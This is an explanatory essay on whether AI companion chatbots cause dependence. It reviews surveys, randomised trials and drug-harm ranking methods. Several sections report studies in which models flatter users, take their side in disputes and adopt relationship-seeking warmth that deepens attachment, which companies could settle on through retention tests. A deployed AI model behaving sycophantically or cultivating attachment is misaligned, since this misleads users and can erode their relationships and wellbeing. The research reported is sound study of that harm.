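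Questionnaires can also fail to measure what people mean by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent on AI, but only five of the 74 used it for companionship. On average, the 74 disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales, and their median response to being "emotionally dependent" on chatbots was the lowest possible. They mostly meant that they turned to AI constantly, used it to save effort and let it do their thinking, and many worried that their own abilities were fading.

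These young adults seem to rely on chatbots for things they can no longer do alone, like a driver who can't find the way without satellite navigation. This may be a real problem, but it has little to do with attachment to a companion. Those who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups, so a screening question about long sessions would not have separated them.

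Many studies combine these different kinds of dependence. Dagnino and colleagues found that researchers often define one kind of problem but measure another. Nearly all of the 37 studies they reviewed relied on surveys, and 20 used college or university students. A high rate of "AI dependence" among students may mostly reflect their use of AI for homework.

### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

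Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues reject the label "ChatGPT addiction" for lack of evidence of impairment. They also point to a long history of moral panics about new technology, and warn that a premature diagnosis could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does damage, and offer accounts from Reddit as concrete examples of the harm that the critics could not find. In UBC's announcement of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, senior author Dongwook Yoon says more bluntly that AI addiction is a growing problem and that "some researchers deny it's even a real issue".

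The reply only partly answers the critics. The Reddit accounts make it hard to maintain that nobody's life has suffered, but they are unverified, so they are not the robust evidence the critics asked for. They also cannot show that the problem is growing, because they were collected for mentioning addiction. In addition, the critics were writing about ChatGPT and similar assistants, while many of the worst accounts concern Character.AI, a somewhat different product. "ChatGPT addiction" could be a poor label for heavy use of a general assistant even if some people have lost control of their use of companions.

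Clinical cases would be better evidence, and a few exist. The review of problematic chatbot use describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and rule out romance, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. This is the sort of impairment the critics were looking for, and it occurred with an amount of use that many people would consider moderate. But he improved while still using the chatbot, which suggests that the romantic fantasy mattered more than chatting itself. His earlier depression also makes it hard to know how much of the impairment the chatbot caused.

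Some psychiatrists want to extend the addiction framework anyway. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose that intensive chatbot use can work like a behavioural addiction and interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint, and the hypothesis still needs to be tested.

### How many users are affected

Published rates of dependence range from a fraction of 1% to about a third. At the high end, the review cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% fell in the addictive range. It also cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17.14% were dependent on AI at first and 24.19% a semester later. AI was spreading quickly, so the increase may be real, but the sample shrank from 5,057 to 3,843, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Both studies measured dependence on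 AI in general, so neither gives a rate for companions.

The most useful low estimate comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI analyzed conversations instead of questionnaires, looking for patterns such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. These patterns are closer to functional impairment than what most questionnaires measure, but OpenAI was assessing its own product and had an interest in a low number.

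Even so, 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time is about 1.2 million people. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, about 800,000 of those cases, or two-thirds, would be false. The true number could therefore be far below 1.2 million, or above it if many attached users never say anything that reveals their attachment.

The percentage also depends on which group of users it is calculated for. Most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, such as work or finding a recipe, and are at little risk of becoming emotionally attached to it. In Pew's survey of American adults, 49% used chatbots and 4% used them for companionship, or about one chatbot user in twelve. If ChatGPT's users worldwide were similar, and everyone OpenAI flagged used it for companionship, about 2% of companion users would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week.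 This rough calculation mixes different populations, but it shows how a problem can be rare among all users and more than ten times as common among the people a companion law would be meant to protect.

None of these figures is a rate of addiction. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to conduct clinical interviews with a random sample of companion users and follow them long enough to distinguish a temporary problem from a lasting disorder.

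### Withdrawal or grief

Companies sometimes take companions away from people who did not intend to quit. In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. The review of problematic chatbot use summarises a study of a Replika forum, where users reacted to the change with grief, anger and distress. The review likens this reaction to withdrawal and takes it as a sign that chatbot use can resemble a behavioural addiction. That inference is weak, because people also feel these emotions when a relationship ends. Some users had also paid for the feature, which would explain some of the anger.

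De Freitas and colleagues studied the same change in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* and found evidence of grief. The update led users to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual, and this feeling predicted how much they mourned. Withdrawal would not obviously depend on whether the companion still seemed the same.

Soulmate, a smaller companion app, closed in September 2023. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) cites research by Jaime Banks that found users feel grief and loss when a companion app shuts down. A closure is less informative than Replika's update because users lose the activity and the character at once, and either loss could explain their distress.

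The reaction to Character.AI's restrictions on minors is also hard to interpret as evidence of dependence. In November 2025, the company began to bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, with a limit of two hours a day as part of the change. According to Psychiatric Times, young users filled forums with "panic and grief" about losing the only "person" who listened to them. A teenager with no other listener would be distressed whether or not they were addicted. Forums also provide little information about users who didn't mind the change and did something else. A study that followed these teenagers for several months could show whether they moved to another app, slept better or became lonelier.

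Namvarpour and colleagues classified 22 of the Drexel posts, which date from before the ban, as withdrawal because the writers were upset about updates or lost features, and only five because the writers kept thinking about Character.AI after quitting. Most of what the study calls withdrawal was therefore distress about a companion that had changed or vanished, often while the app was still available. One teenager, who had not yet lost anything, could not sleep for fear that their "lover" would be gone by morning. In 17 other posts, teenagers had stopped using the app because its filters had made it dull, including one who used to spend more than ten hours a day on it. These posts are hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy users generally suffer when they stop.

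Offering users a substitute companion would help to distinguish withdrawal from grief. Another brand of cigarette relieves a smoker's withdrawal, but meeting a new partner does not end a widower's grief. If users who lose a companion feel better as soon as they get an equally capable one with a different name and history, they were probably missing the activity. If they reject the new one and long for the old, they are grieving. Six of the Drexel posts described trying similar sites, and at least one of those teenagers still missed the original, which is very weak evidence of grief.

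If users voluntarily gave up their companion for a week, knowing it would be unchanged when they returned, grief could not explain any distress they felt. Ordinary longing still could, since couples miss each other when one of them travels. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether users managed to stay away, and whether they slept, worked and saw friends as usual. Companies already run the reverse of this test whenever an update changes a companion's personality but leaves the app available. Their records would show whether users then gradually stopped using the app, switched to a new character or spent weeks trying to get the old one back.

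## Dose: what experiments show about exposure and its effects

Taking an AI companion away for a week changes a person's dose, or amount of exposure. For a drug, the dose is usually the weight of the active chemical, such as 500 milligrams of paracetamol, together with how often the person takes it. Pharmacologists measure a drug's effect at different doses and plot the results as a dose-response curve. A typical curve stays flat until the dose reaches a threshold, then climbs and levels off.

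Each effect of a drug varies with dose in its own way. Two tablets of paracetamol relieve a headache, while a large overdose can destroy the liver, so whether paracetamol is harmful depends on how much someone takes. The same may be true of AI companions, but what counts as a dose is less clear. It could be minutes of use, the number of conversations, or the strength of a trait such as warmth or flattery.

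### Minutes of use

Measuring dose in minutes is easy, but it treats an hour of fantasy role-play and an hour of talk about a divorce as the same dose. A bigger problem is that users choose how long to spend. People in severe pain take more painkillers, so the heaviest users in a survey would report the most pain, even though the pills work. Loneliness may likewise lead people to talk to companions more.

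*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness among active users, although heavier users had smaller social networks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. These surveys can't show whether companions reduce time spent with friends or people without friends turn to companions. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning exposure at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start.

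A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned how people used ChatGPT, but not how much time they spent on it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). OpenAI's report on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), states that 2,539 people were recruited, of whom 981 finished.

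The trial's most worrying results concern daily time spent with the chatbot, which participants chose for themselves. Those who spent longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less with real people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The largest coefficient was 0.10, for emotional dependence, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose life got worse in the second week might have both talked to the chatbot more and become lonelier. Phang and colleagues also divided participants into ten groups by total use and found significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence among the heaviest users.

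Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes, which is still light compared with the cases on Reddit. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. Nearly three-quarters of its participants had never used a companion chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, so they could show that design affects how long people stay. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.6 and expressive-voice users 6.2, about 40% more than text. The trial also found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is less trustworthy, because matching people on time loses part of the benefit of randomising. Six minutes a day is typical for the expressive voice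 but above average for text, so the comparison is between keen text users and ordinary voice users.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. It had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

OpenAI's data also show how much self-selection can mislead. In a sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most signs of emotional content appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But in the trial, text conversations were more emotional than voice conversations. People who are free to choose probably use text for work and voice for company, so the difference in ordinary use may have little to do with voice itself.

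### Warmth as a dose

A better candidate for dose is something the experimenter controls. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted it while the model was running to create five versions on a scale from −1 to +1. At −1, the model was cold and formal. At 0, it behaved as its developer had released it. At +1, it was humorous, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

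The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. About 89% completed the study.

Participants found the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. The warm versions also made people 6.0 points sadder when the conversations ended and increased their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. All of these effects peaked at +0.5 and were weaker at +1. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

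The curve therefore bends down at high doses, whereas Kirk and colleagues note that larger doses of addictive drugs typically produce more dependence. Very intense warmth seems to put people off. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that tests different versions for retention would probably settle near the peak without intending to. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on their scale and that models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. A rule that banned only the most extreme displays of emotion could leave the version that causes the most attachment on the market.

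The curve describes the average member of the public. Some people may become most attached to the intense version that most people dislike, and such people are probably more common among companion users than in a representative sample. The position of the peak is approximate because there were only five levels.

After a month, the estimated difference between the warm and cold versions' effects on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. This is strong evidence that warmth made no important difference to the average participant's mental health in that time. Everyone in the comparison used an AI, so the result doesn't show that using either version was harmless.

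The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. But they were not clearly worse off than if they had barely used the AI, because they were doing about as well as a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Those who discussed politics were doing better than this group. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker, but it suggests that people who had emotional conversations with AI missed a benefit more than they were harmed.

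### Wanting and liking

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between wanting a drug and liking it. The distinction is central to the incentive-sensitisation theory, which the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993. The theory holds that repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system lastingly over-responsive to the drug and to cues associated with it, such as a pipe or a street corner. The cues then trigger a strong urge to take the drug. Pleasure depends on partly different brain systems, so wanting can increase while liking stays the same or fades. This would explain why some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy, and why they relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

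The companion trial at first appears to show the same pattern. In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, somewhat faster with the warm models.

People's liking for the warm models fell slightly, by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month. About half of the narrowing in the gap between the warm and cold models' ratings came from people growing to like the cold models more.

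The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. Sadness also rose among people who used the cold models, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People are often sad when something ends, such as a job or an evening class, even if they were fairly indifferent to it while it lasted. In the theory, wanting is a pull triggered by cues, which is different from sadness at an ending or a stated intention to use companions in future. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the model, so it couldn't show whether they would have used it more over time.

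In the one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although this again compares people from two separate studies. Warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, some probably out of politeness.

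Falling excitement and growing distress at separation are also common in good marriages. Kirk and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people in a healthy relationship come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. A three-week American trial of advice from AI makes this reply less convincing. Its participants felt slightly more understood over time by both a flattering model and a neutral one (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*).

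The British trial also classified participants by how their ratings changed. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. When the warm model is also used for emotional conversations, the estimate is one more in every 11. The first estimate implies that about 25% of people with a warm model and 21% with a cold one showed the pattern. A fifth of people are unlikely to be forming a dependency on a chatbot that avoids friendship and talks to them for ten minutes a day, so the 23% must include a good deal of ordinary fluctuation and is less informative than the difference between the groups.

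The trial therefore shows that warm AI can become less enjoyable while people remain attached to it, but it does not show sensitisation. For a closer test, researchers could message former users in their old companion's voice months later, measure how much effort or money they would spend to reply, and compare this with how much they enjoyed the conversation.

### Flattery

Experimenters can also vary sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters had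 behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages about a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

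The word "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this trust and willingness to return, which people can also feel toward a good dentist. Each participant had only one session, so the study can't show that anyone came to find it hard to stop using the model.

The study also compared two extremes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may therefore come from the second model's criticism, and two points are too few to establish a dose-response curve. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

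Ibrahim and colleagues improved on this design by adding a neutral model and following people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). The sycophantic group also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

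An effect of 0.20 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile for social satisfaction. The change is modest, but three weeks is a short time. The researchers treated satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and they chose situations in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, where flattery is most likely to matter. Sycophantic AI was worse than neutral AI for social satisfaction, but the result doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied without any AI.

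Letting people choose a style is unlikely to solve the problem. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted most to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also lower the dose for people who already use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension that blocked 36 services.

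Loneliness in the 14-day group fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than in the one-day group, and people in the 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work.

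Most participants in the trial were not companion users. More than 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. We can't tell from the trial whether someone whose main confidant is an AI would become much lonelier without it or would have more to gain from calling a friend.

The study offers some evidence about withdrawal. Mood and general well-being did not differ significantly between the groups, so the typical user of a general assistant seems able to stop for two weeks without feeling worse. However, a bad first day or two might not show up in that average, and the researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who found the idea unbearable.

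The results also count against measuring dose in daily minutes. After stopping, the heaviest daily users' loneliness fell no more than other people's, though it should have fallen the most if daily minutes determined the effect. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping. Doctors measure a smoker's exposure in pack-years, which combine the daily number of cigarettes with years of smoking, and AI use may also need a measure of accumulated exposure. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since people who adopted ChatGPT early differ from later users in many ways.

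Participants in the trial also knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from AI to help them may have reported that it did. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the study period's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so those who remained in each group may not have been fully comparable. But Zhao and colleagues reached similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts.

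### Evidence that companions help

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that they believed was human. Participants rated their loneliness before and after.

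Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after a chat with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 after a chat with a person, almost identical effects of 0.25 and 0.24 standard deviations. Loneliness fell by about 3 points after watching YouTube, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and rose by about 5 points after doing nothing.

The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for wrongly answering a question about what the survey had asked them. The results held when the researchers included these people, though excluding half a sample would normally be a serious problem. The small groups are more of a concern, because only 54 people in the main analysis chatted with the AI and 46 with a person. This makes the finding that the AI was as good as a human imprecise. The human was also a stranger recruited online who typed for 15 minutes, which is a low standard for human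 company.

In a second experiment, with 1,072 people, some participants talked with a chatbot every day for a week, and the study found that this consistently reduced loneliness. The control group only filled in a survey, which took 1.4 minutes a day, while the chatbot group spent almost 20 minutes. Any pleasant daily activity might have helped, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from companionship. More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, compared with 14%), and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

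In another experiment, they compared the companion with an AI assistant that showed no empathy, and found that "feeling heard" helped explain the relief. This makes it less likely that the benefit was just distraction. It also suggests that the same trait may cause both the comfort and the attachment, which would make it hard to design a product that produces only one.

Longer comparisons give mixed results. De Freitas's review cites a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The review also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion improved in well-being compared with students not given one. A wellness app may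 have little in common with a product designed to keep people talking.

Defenders of companions also cite a survey of students who used Replika (Maples and colleagues, 2024). According to De Freitas and colleagues, the students were lonelier than average but felt that Replika gave them a high level of social support. The survey's title refers to "suicide mitigation", and if a companion has kept even a few people alive, that would outweigh a lot of wasted time. But a survey of current users leaves out people who quit because they found Replika useless or harmful. It also can't show what would have happened to the students without the app. A student in a crisis might have called a friend or a helpline, or might have had nobody. Critics of companions can't consistently accept accounts of harm on Reddit as proof while dismissing these accounts of benefit, because both come from self-selected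 users.

### How relief and harm could both be real

Each conversation with an AI companion could relieve loneliness for an evening while the habit slowly reduces contact with other people. Nasal decongestant spray has a similar pattern. It clears a blocked nose within minutes, but using it for weeks can itself cause congestion. A researcher who measured users' breathing just before and after each dose would find a benefit every time.

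Suppose a man's loneliness is 40 on a 100-point scale, and each conversation with his AI companion lowers it by 7 points until he goes to bed. If he gradually stops calling his friends and his usual level rises by one point a month, it will be 52 after a year. Each conversation will still make him feel 7 points better, and he may sincerely tell a researcher that the companion is the best thing in his life. But even right after a conversation, his loneliness will be 45, which is higher than before he started using the companion.

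The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The 15-minute study found relief, the British trial found a lift in mood that shrank over the month and left no lasting benefit, and people who gave up ChatGPT became slightly less lonely. However, these studies involved different products and people, and none followed companion users for long enough to show whether their usual level of loneliness rose. The long-term effect could also be better than the short-term one if, for example, a shy person practised conversation with a companion, gained confidence and made friends.

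To find out, researchers would need to randomise access among people who want a companion and follow them for at least a year. They could recruit lonely adults who had not yet used one and assign them to a warm companion, a less warm companion, regular texting with a human volunteer, or none of these. To test the effect of time spent as well, they could randomly assign daily time limits to some of the companion users. They would analyse all participants in their assigned groups, including those who quit or ignored the limit.

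The timing of the measurements would matter as much as how participants are assigned to groups. Researchers should ask about loneliness straight after conversations, to capture relief, and at random times on other days, to capture the person's usual level. They should also record how often participants see friends, because if companions are harmful, this contact should fall before loneliness rises. At the end, everyone should go without the companion for a few weeks. If the companion group is then lonelier than the group that never had one, using the companion made people lonelier in its absence, even if conversations brought relief at the time.

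Such a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, by a standard rule of thumb, to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the ChatGPT abstinence study. Four groups would need 6,400 people, or about 8,000 if a fifth dropped out. Even a trial of that size would be too small to measure rare outcomes such as suicide. It would also need rules for stopping if participants came to harm. Companies that make AI companions could recruit that many people far more easily than a university could, and they already use random assignment in their routine retention tests.

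## Harm: how experts rank drugs

A trial could measure how AI companions affect loneliness, but people would still have to judge whether slightly more loneliness among a million people is worse than a handful of suicides. Comparing drugs requires the same kind of judgment. Heroin kills by overdose and tobacco by cancer, while much of alcohol's harm falls on people other than the drinker. Expert panels put such different harms on one scale by scoring them, weighting the scores and adding them up, a method called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA).

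The best-known ranking is *Drug harms in the UK*, which David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published in *The Lancet* in 2010. Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies drugs, had published a simpler ranking in 2007. He advised the British government until the Home Secretary sacked him in late 2009 over his views on drug harms. The 2010 ranking uses criteria developed in 2009 by the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the government's expert body on drug law. ACMD's *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* describes how the council developed them and presents the model as "illustrative rather than absolute".

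### How the 2010 panel reached its scores

The panel met for one day and scored 20 drugs, including alcohol, heroin, khat and magic mushrooms. It used nine criteria for harm to users and seven for harm to others. It then gave the criteria weights that add up to 100.

| Criterion | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm to users** | | **45.8** |
| Drug-specific mortality | Deaths from the drug's own toxicity | 5.1 |
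| Drug-related mortality | Lives shortened in other ways, such as lung cancer or road accidents | 6.4 |
| Drug-specific damage | Direct physical damage, such as cirrhosis | 4.1 |
| Drug-related damage | Indirect physical damage, such as infections and self-harm | 4.1 |
| Dependence | The urge to continue despite bad consequences | 5.7 |
| Drug-specific mental impairment | Intoxication, drug-induced psychosis | 5.7 |
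| Drug-related mental impairment | Mood disorders that follow from drug use | 5.7 |
| Loss of tangibles | Income, housing, jobs, a clean criminal record | 4.5 |
| Loss of relationships | Family and friends | 4.5 |
| **Harm to others** | | **54.2** |
| Injury | Violence, traffic accidents, harm to a fetus | 11.5 |
| Crime | Theft and similar crime, beyond possession and supply | 10.2 |
| Environmental damage | Toxic waste, discarded needles | 3.8 |
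| Family adversities | Family breakdown, child neglect | 8.9 |
| International damage | Deforestation, destabilised countries | 3.8 |
| Economic cost | Health care, police, prisons, lost productivity | 12.8 |
| Community | Decline in social cohesion and local reputation | 3.2 |

For each criterion, the panel agreed which drug was worst and gave it 100, with 0 meaning no harm. It then scored the other drugs in proportion, on what statisticians call a ratio scale, so a drug that did half as much harm as the worst one got 50.

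These scores depend on judgement as well as evidence. For drug-specific mortality, ACMD proposed comparing a drug's lethal dose with its usual dose. A drug that kills at ten times the usual dose would score 50, and one that kills at three times the usual dose would score 100. The second drug is more than three times as dangerous by this measure, but its score is only twice as high. ACMD acknowledged that converting a measurement into a score this way is a value judgement.

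A score of 100 for environmental damage represents a different amount of harm from a score of 100 for economic cost. The panel therefore used swing weighting, which sets each criterion's weight by how much the move from its lowest to its highest score matters. ACMD compares this to temperature scales, since going from 0 to 100 is a bigger change in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. Panel members have to ask how much harm the worst drug on a criterion does and how much they care about that harm. Someone who cares deeply about the environment can still give environmental damage a low weight if even the worst drug does little of it.

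Panels first weight related criteria against each other in small groups. Among the four physical harms to users, the 2010 weights are equivalent to giving drug-related mortality 100, drug-specific mortality 80 and the two kinds of damage 64 each. The panel then compared the most heavily weighted criteria across groups and rescaled all the weights to add up to 100, keeping their ratios.

A drug's overall harm score is the weighted sum of its 16 scores:

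H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

Here s₁ is the drug's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight as a fraction of 1, such as 0.051 for drug-specific mortality. If U is the drug's weighted average score for harm to users and O is its weighted average score for harm to others, the formula becomes:

H = 0.46U + 0.54O

Alcohol scored highest at 72, followed by heroin at 55 and crack at 54. Powder cocaine scored 27, tobacco 26, and the sedative GHB 19. The scores had almost no correlation with the drugs' legal classes in Britain (0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation).

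### Why tobacco scored so close to GHB

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argued that the formula adds two quantities that do not belong in one sum. Their example is tobacco and GHB. The panel judged the two drugs equally harmful to their users, with 37 each, and gave tobacco 17 and GHB 2 for harm to others:

- Tobacco: 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 17 = 17.0 + 9.2 ≈ 26
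- GHB: 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 2 = 17.0 + 1.1 ≈ 18

(The published score for GHB is 19, but rounding can explain the difference.) On a ratio scale, the published scores mean tobacco does about a third more harm than GHB. Yet Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, or 170 smokers for each GHB user.

The result is odd because the panel scored harm to users per person but scored harm to others mainly as a total for the whole country. The number of smokers therefore affects only tobacco's 9 points for harm to others, not its 17 points for harm to smokers, who suffer most of the damage that tobacco does.

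Either quantity would make sense alone. Someone deciding what to take needs to know the harm per user, while a government needs to know the total, roughly the harm per user multiplied by the amount of use. With a crude correction in which tobacco keeps its 17 points for harm to users and GHB gets 1/170 of that, GHB's overall score falls to about 1.2, and tobacco's is about 22 times as high. The exact figure means little, because a real panel would also have to reset the weights.

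The mixture also hides much of what a policy achieves. Suppose half of Britain's smokers quit and nothing else changed. The total harm to smokers would roughly halve, but tobacco's score would fall only from 26 to about 22, because smoking would harm each remaining smoker as much as before. Caulkins and colleagues call hiding the number of users this way "analytical malpractice".

ACMD had been open about the mixture. It even listed as an advantage that the model could compare a very harmful drug that few people use with a milder one that many use. Judging by tobacco and GHB, the model is worst at this comparison.

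### Objections that a better count would not answer

Even if users were counted properly, the ranking would still depend on how much weight the panel gave each kind of harm. Scientists can estimate how many people a drug kills, but they have no special authority on how much a death matters compared with a burglary. The British panel gave crime a weight of 10.2 and family adversities 8.9. A European panel that repeated the exercise in 2015 gave them 2.9 and 11.6. The British panel thus judged that the worst drug for crime did slightly more harm through crime than the worst drug for families did to families, while the European panel judged that it did a quarter as much. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in crime, but data can't show how much crime should matter.

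The different weights barely changed the order. *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy* (Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the British and European rankings, though it notes that the European panel only partly rescored the drugs. Caulkins and colleagues are right that experts' values may not match the public's, but this seems to distort the ranking less than the confusion over the number of users does.

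They also object that the ranking leaves out benefits. A ranking of surgical operations by harm alone would put many life-saving ones near the top. Alcohol is legal largely because people value its pleasures, while governments ignore the benefits that users see in illegal drugs. Caulkins and colleagues accept that politics works this way but see no reason for an analysis to do the same. A harm-only score for AI companions would likewise leave out the relief from loneliness that some experiments have found.

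Many of the harms also depend on the law. Small, primitive methamphetamine laboratories pollute their surroundings, but this would stop if legal factories made the drug. Prison costs and criminal records count towards a drug's score, so a ban can create part of the harm that people cite to defend it. A ban can also lower a drug's score by keeping use low, and the small total harm that results is no reason to lift the ban. It is therefore a mistake to argue that an illegal drug should be legal because alcohol does more harm.

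A government also can't just ban every drug above a certain score. With the 2010 results, any cut-off between 27 and 54 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, which people can easily turn into crack.

The most technical objection is that a weighted sum assumes a given harm matters just as much whatever the drug's other effects are. This is plainly false of dependence. Caulkins and colleagues point out that people cannot do without water but it does them no damage, while arsenic is deadly but has no appeal. Neither is much of a problem for drug policy, because the danger comes from drugs that both damage people and keep people taking them.

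Under the 2010 weights, adding up scores can badly understate the harm of a drug that is both addictive and physically destructive. A substance with the maximum score for dependence and no other harm would get 5.7 points. A poison with the maximum score on all four physical harms, and no other, would get 19.7, slightly more than GHB. A drug that combined the two would get 25.4 from these five criteria, less than tobacco's total, although it would be as addictive and as physically destructive as any drug on the list.

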